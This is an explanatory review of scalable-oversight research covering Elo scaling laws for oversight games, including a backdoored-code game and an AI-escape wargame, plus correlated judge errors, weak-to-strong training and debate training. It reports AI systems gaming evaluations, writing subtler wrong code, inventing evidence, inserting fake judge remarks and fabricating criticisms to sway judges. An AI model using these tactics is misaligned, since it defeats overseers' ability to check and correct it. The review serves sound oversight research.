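An experiment with one judge and one model can show whether supervision works at one gap in ability, but not how quickly it gets worse as the gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that decline with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results based on players' past games.

### From a rating gap to a chance of success

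They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get something past the Guard. The difference between their ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Here G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 100 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 36%. At 200 points it is 24%, and at 400 points it is 9%.

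Each model played both roles and got a separate rating for each, since a model that is good at deceiving others may be bad at noticing deception. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted a curve to predict a model's rating in a game from its Chatbot Arena rating.

The curve has up to three parts. Models below some level of general ability cannot really play the game, so their game ratings stay flat. Above that level, ratings rise in a straight line, then level off when extra ability no longer helps. The researchers first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can win on their next turn, because the opponent can only bring the total to between 17 and 20. Once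 models had worked out the best strategy, their ratings levelled off.

The slope of the line determines how much a general advantage is worth in the game. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each extra 100 points of general rating adds only 50 points to a Houdini's game rating. A Houdini with a general lead of 400 points then leads by 200 points in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If the full 400 points carried over to the game, the Guard would win 9% of the time.

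### Four oversight games

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the player who is secretly killing them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

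| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Guard's estimated success, 400 general points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

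All four percentages are extrapolations, because the 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates also assume that the lines never level off, which is doubtful for Backdoor Code. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. Once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, it can improve little further in this way, so the Guard might do considerably better than 10%.

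### Would smaller steps help?

The percentages in the table already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final Houdini's general rating is 800 points higher than the first Guard's. Suppose also that each point of general rating adds one point to either player's game rating, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini with the same general rating.

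| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best without the Guard's built-in advantage, because extra steps would only add chances to fail. They calculated the results for these chains from single games and did not run a full chain. In a real chain, a model that had deceived its Guard would go on to supervise the next model, so the steps might not be independent.

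The games are useful for comparing kinds of supervision. The results suggest looking for tasks where the Guard has the advantage at equal ability and gains more than the Houdini from extra ability. But the win rates do not estimate how often real supervision would fail. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to, and playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The scoring the researchers describe also has no penalty for false alarms, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would always win at Backdoor Code.

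### Do trained judges go out of date?

A judge trained on the answers of today's models will soon have to evaluate answers from better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much accuracy a judge loses when this happens. They used DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

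The study divided the nine models that wrote answers into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On DeepScaleR, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. A judge saw one right and one wrong answer by the same model and had to pick the right one. It got credit only if it picked correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

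The researchers trained three judge models on GPT-4o's judgements, using three training methods. These are the results on DeepScaleR, in percent, for the method that combined the other two:

| Judge | Trained on weaker models, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker models, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger models, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
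| Mistral 24B | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Across all the training methods, judges trained on the weaker models' answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points of accuracy when they switched to judging the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points and the gains were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Outdated training does not explain the whole loss. According to the published accuracies, the same judge models without special training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers to DeepScaleR problems. Both groups answered the same questions, so the stronger models' mistakes must have been harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that weak models' answers are easier to reject because they often contradict themselves. A strong model is more likely to make one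 early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues concluded that it gives most of the same benefit, but their accuracy figures do not support this. With one of the training methods, further training raised the three judges' accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while retraining from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. The further training was shorter, so a longer run might have done better.

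Judges often had more trouble with unfamiliar questions than with better answers. They scored up to 10 points lower on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training. Retraining a judge also requires an answer key, which overseers may not have when the model outperforms them.

### Why do judges and models make the same mistakes?

Like AI code reviewers, other judges can share a model's blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

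P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both models accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, this overlap rises to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation between models from the same family when they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. For models from different families the average was 0.26, which would lower the share of false claims that both models accept in the example to about 8.2%. Using models from the same family but reducing one model's error rate from 20% to 15% would have almost the same effect. In the experiments on 15 open models, using different families lowered the share from 9.8%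 to 8.9% with one kind of classifier but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

A consistency check can detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

#### Better models, more similar mistakes

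*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, and so were more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this, because good models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

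The researchers also used one model as the judge, scoring other models against its answers. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because the judge shared some of their mistakes. It underrated models that were more accurate, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. In scalable oversight the model is better than its judge, so the judge may often reject correct answers that it does not understand.

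Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. The measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

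Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

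Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They compared each model with others of roughly equal ability. A much weaker judge may share fewer of a strong model's mistakes, but it will make more of its own.

#### Does a panel of judges help?

If judges make the same mistakes, adding more of them achieves little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on the average correlation φ between their errors:

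effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). The whole panel was wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions in the main test, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. In two other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, Kohli identified the best judge from the results, which would be impossible without ground truth.

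The cause of the overlap is uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge model. Possible reasons include similar training, overly literal reading of the instructions and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to tell which was responsible. Kohli's ground truth also depended on interpretation, so some of the shared "errors" may come from models reading a sentence differently from most people.

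### Can a strong model learn from a weak judge's labels?

Most of the methods so far try to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong generalisation accepts the weak verdicts and relies on the stronger model to learn something better from them. Burns and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 by training large models on labels from smaller ones.

A larger model trained on a smaller one's labels may already have most of the abilities the task requires from its earlier training, and need the labels only to learn which task to perform. If so, it can do better than its supervisor. It might instead learn to copy the smaller model's mistakes.

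On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Changing the training to reinforce GPT-4's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the share to nearly 80%.

The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task a reward model performs in RLHF. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models. In chess puzzles, where a large gap between the models also hurt results, passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped. This is some evidence for supervising in smaller steps, although none of these models was trying to deceive its supervisor.

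Shared mistakes matter here too. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes had been less like its supervisor's. These are the average accuracies, calculated from the published differences:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
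| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The supervisor started out more accurate because it had already trained on the task. The strong model also learned things from its supervisor that it did not learn from correct labels. On examples that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time.

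*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a stronger model gains most from an intermediate number of labels from a weaker one. It cites large experiments in which additional labels eventually eliminated the gain.

### What did Anthropic's automated researchers achieve?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to search for better ways of learning from weak labels. The strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor was an older one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a set of chat tasks.

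Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, or 800 hours in total. They designed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings in a forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. The best method recovered 97% of the gap, and the project cost about $18,000. Anthropic hopes that giving agents well-defined problems like this one will leave its researchers more time for problems that depend on human judgement.

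The agents could test their ideas against correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman model could not do. A server used those answers to compute the share of the gap that each submitted idea recovered. So although the weak supervisor provided the training labels, the agents could use these scores to keep whatever worked on this dataset and these two models.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, about twice as much as the human researchers' method recovered there. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding results worse.

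Some agents also gamed the experiment. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. In a task to predict whether code was correct, an agent found that it could run the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and warned that people will need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

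Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so other methods might still work on larger models. But the agents had tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with, and Anthropic suggested letting future agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search.

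## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a weaker judge?

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels its examples before the strong model starts to learn, so the strong model's answers can't affect the labels. In reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new answer, so the model can learn which mistakes the judge will approve.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. It found that RLHF made two small models better at persuading people but hardly any better at their tasks. Others have since challenged part of that result.

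### Correct, approved and rewarded

Wen and colleagues distinguished three measures of an answer:

- **Correctness** is what the developers want. Establishing it can take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- **Human approval** is the verdict of an ordinary judge with limited time.
- **The training reward** is an automatic score that imitates human approval.

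Only the training reward affects what the model learns. If the model exploits a flaw that only the automatic score has, developers can find out by reading a few answers, which will score well but look bad. A flaw that the score shares with human judges is harder to notice, because human approval rises with the reward and developers believe the model has improved.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Llama 2 model on QuALITY reading questions and a DeepSeek model on APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. On the reading questions, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

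The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of its APPS tests, so a program that passed all 34 tests received no more reward than one that passed only those two.

On the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

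| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, people's accuracy ended up below chance.

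The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase does not come from just a few of them. The evidence is weaker for programs, where the increase in errors across the ten judges only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading experiments).

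### How the mistakes became harder to see

The programming judges often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs. In one problem, people queue at a cinema where tickets cost 25 roubles, and each person holds a 25, 50 or 100 rouble note. The program has to work out whether the clerk can always give change. The original model's program looked at the notes of the previous two people, and a judge saw that this would go wrong at the front of the queue. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious error. The judge wrote five tests, and the program passed them all.

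The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model also split its wrong programs into fewer functions and used more tangled loops and conditions. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The error in the original model's program was easy to locate because the code was clearly laid out. The trained model's program was so hard to follow that the judge relied on tests, and the program passed them.

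The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

On the reading questions, both the original model and the trained one invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently. For a question about open-access journals, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

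Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activations. They adapted a detector that had almost perfectly identified bad programs written by a model with a deliberate backdoor. On the model they had trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. As with planted bugs in code review, success at catching deliberate misbehaviour may be poor evidence that a method can catch the accidental kind.

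### Was the experiment fair?

Three minutes is too short to read a QuALITY story, and judges with more time would have caught more mistakes. The results therefore apply less well to careful experts, but hurried judgement is common in practice, and a person overseeing a much stronger model would lack skill even with unlimited time. The models' small size is a more serious limitation. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 had little chance of solving many of these problems, while a more capable model can often earn the reward by answering correctly.

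The reward based on two easy tests correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The two tests were therefore a reasonable stand-in for these judges, although they did not check most of what makes a program correct.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness, rewarding programs only if they passed every test. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to be the main reason mistakes became more convincing.

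In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a bigger problem in the published code. While trying to build on the reading experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut off each story after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. As a result, the trained model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it.

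Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%, and the reward rose with it. When they went back to shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

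The researchers attribute all of the reward hacking in the original training runs to the missing text. Their last test does not support this, because the hacking did not return when the text was missing again. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference too. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may still have become more persuasive, but only a new study with human judges could show whether it had, and they did not run one.

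Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people in a hurry cannot check a long text either. This is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, though the paper should have mentioned it. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model being trained, because doing so left little incentive for honesty.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the model trained on true correctness presumably worked under the same limits, and its false positive rate rose much less. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with higher limits or a stronger model.

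The two teams agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. Other experiments also point to this risk. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

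*RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to people rating responses before they know the consequences, and proposes collecting ratings after simulating those consequences. For example, a shopper who rates a recommendation immediately may reward a confident promise that they could mark down as false after seeing the product. In the experiments, training on these later ratings led to better outcomes for users. The method works only if someone can simulate the consequences and they reveal the mistake, but a subtle bug might not cause trouble for years.

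### Can a model judge resist?

A model judge can read every attempt, so RLAIF needs no separate reward model to imitate it. But the judge then faces the same opponent many thousands of times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down the score that a judge gives an answer:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias covers anything the judge rewards for the wrong reasons, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Asking the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces the random error but not the bias. If training the model to sound confident adds 0.3 to every score, while the same amount of training could raise true quality by only 0.1, the model will learn the tone first.

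Zhou (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with a judge that had no answer key. The judge passed more and more of the answers, but accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also passed the wrong answers, so switching judges would not have exposed the errors.

A panel of judges may not help either. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a varied panel might reduce. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a doubt that several judges share remains after they vote and grows in training. Where the judges were only somewhat reluctant to approve, the trained model refused outright.

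### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to support the judge while training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Most debate experiments have instead tested whether arguments help a judge reach one verdict. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for scoring.

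In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The researchers asked the judge eight times and averaged the verdicts. If the judge accepted the solution six times out of eight, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both roles could reason at any length before writing, and the judge did not see this reasoning.

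Without a critic, accuracy rose briefly and then fell while the reward continued to rise. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The model had learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted claims without checking them.

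With a critic, the judge's accuracy held up for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. These are the highest accuracies on problems kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45%, but this represents only 21 extra correct answers per 1,000 problems. It would have been 24% if the peak with a critic had been one point lower, and 67% if it had been one point higher. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

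Comparing the methods at their peaks probably understates the benefit. Developers need an answer key to know when the baseline has peaked. Without one, they would see the reward rising and keep training, and the model would get worse. A method that stays near its peak is safer to use when there is no answer key.

However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of their training examples taught the model to write solutions. Slower learning can postpone reward hacking on its own, so the critic may not be the only cause of the delay. The judge was also not very weak, since it could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model could at the start.

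#### What else the team tried

Most of the alternatives failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, as is usual in RLHF, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps should have made them easier to check, but it lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn during training was no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to improve along with the writer. If so, adding a fixed critic such as CriticGPT, whose effect on training OpenAI never tested, might achieve little. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising it added little. That experiment selected the best of several sampled answers instead of training the model, which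 optimises less strongly against the judge.

Tricks for fooling the judge also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded by the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones. The model rewarded by the judge received almost as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of problem. If the judge is easy to fool on a few training problems, a model could therefore learn a trick that works everywhere.

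### Why the critic could write only 150 words

The critic earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were wrong. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter account with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy then collapsed. Rejecting right answers weakens the writer's incentive to produce them. In the extreme case, where the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong answers both earn nothing.

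The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for anything over the limit. All three limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated the game.

A 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining the flaws that a weak judge most needs help with, since these are likely to take the longest to explain. In 150 words, a critic can point out that a solution does not account for negative numbers, but it may not be able to explain why a plausible step in a long proof fails. A judge who cannot follow the explanation will probably accept the proof.

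Even short critiques were often poor. The critic found skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward overrode this instruction, and later it rarely conceded anything.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, which they compare to a lawyer arguing as hard as possible for one side. Only the writer's first answer matters after training, so the critic can exaggerate as long as the writer learns to produce correct solutions. But one model played both roles in these experiments, so the model that goes into use has also practised bluffing.

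An honest critic was difficult to train. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded only for that. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

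#### A weaker judge

To test a larger gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the writer reply to the critic helped more. With both, the final accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critic. The reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

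The arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the writer of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals. The writer replied in capitals too. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides, perhaps because each side gave it reasons to doubt the other.

The method still worked when the model was told to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, because the model could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead its judge in earlier training might not stop so easily, and two copies with a common aim could collude.

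### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions for a weaker judge, with less reassuring results. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with several turns, the critic first agreed that a solution was right and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

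Accuracy could improve even as the judge got worse because reinforcement learning depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, not on how high the rewards are. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones at the start, and 30% and 10% later. It now rejects most right answers, but they are still more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward. The difference has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 20, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. Rejecting right answers is therefore less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, up to the point where the judge rejects everything.

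Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that could solve most of their problems and recognise correct solutions before training, so they had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions, so it could earn more reward by getting better at them.

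This is plausible, but the length limit may matter at least as much. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write freely, it too exploited the judge on the harder problems with the more capable model. They say this is probably the default result of training with debate. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of their game, in which the critic gained only from rejection and had the last word. The main debate version at Google DeepMind had both rules, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Testing short and long critiques on both sets of problems would help settle this.

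### Can a weak model teach by suggesting revisions?

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026) describes a method in which the weak model gives no verdict, so the model being trained cannot learn to win a favourable one. The weak model only suggests a direction for revision, such as addressing a condition the answer ignores or checking a boundary case. It does not need to have the right answer to do this.

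Each round of training has four steps:

1. The strong model answers a question eight times.
2. The weak model comments on each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer in light of the comment.
4. The researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.

The strong model then learns to behave without the comments as it would with them. Training reduces the following quantity, added up over every token of the original answer:

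KL( predictions without the comment ‖ predictions with the comment )

The strong model is thus its own teacher, and the weak model's comment only changes the information the teacher is given. After each round, the strong model makes different mistakes, and the weak model comments on those.

The comments were already useful before any training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 61.6% on its first attempt and 72.1% after revising with comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter version. Some improvement is expected from a second attempt, but the score was only 68.0% when two independent attempts counted as a success if either was right. On 60 competition mathematics problems, comments from a model that solved 40% alone raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

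These are the results of training, averaged over eight answers to each question and measured without any comments:

| Test | Strong model | Before training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

Scores on IFEval rose substantially. On GPQA, scores went up and down between rounds, and most of the gain had disappeared by the last one. The GPQA test had only 121 questions, and the researchers used the test scores to pick the best round.

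The larger problem is that the filter keeps only the comments that led to a correct revision, so it depends on knowing which revisions are correct. The weak model does not supply this answer key, so some of the improvement may come from the key rather than the comments. Applying the same filter to revisions made without comments would help to separate the two effects. For a task that nobody can check, a judge would have to replace the answer key, and the strong model could learn to exploit that judge.

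## How far do the results carry over to tasks without a checkable answer?

In most experiments so far, researchers could score the judge because they had a right answer to compare against. People most need oversight where nobody knows the right answer, as with a research report, a business strategy or an argument that a new AI system is safe. A critique or debate may change a judge's verdict in these cases, but without ground truth it is hard to tell whether the new verdict is better.

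In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks without clear criteria for success "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People recognise a bus in a photograph even if they cannot say exactly how, and Bowkis and colleagues think people also judge ordinary writing well enough to train models on their feedback. The dangerous cases are those in which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. A panel of them would have agreed that the aether exists, and any judge scored against the panel would have been marked down for correctly denying it.

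### What can stand in for an answer key?

Tests with planted flaws, like those used for summaries and code, cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. They can still expose weaknesses that don't show in a judge's overall preferences. In *CompareDR* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on which of two research reports was better in 69 of 80 cases (86.25%). When it had to recognise the effect of 119 deliberate changes to reports, its macro-F1 was 64.2%. The two scores are on different scales, but a judge can evidently agree with people on most overall comparisons and still misjudge many specific changes.

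Expert panels are the usual standard in sandwiching. They work well if the experts agree for good reasons, but experts often disagree on open-ended work. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise to evaluate research reports, and their agreement was 68.44%. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference in which two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. The conference rejected most submissions, so the committees would have agreed on many papers by chance.

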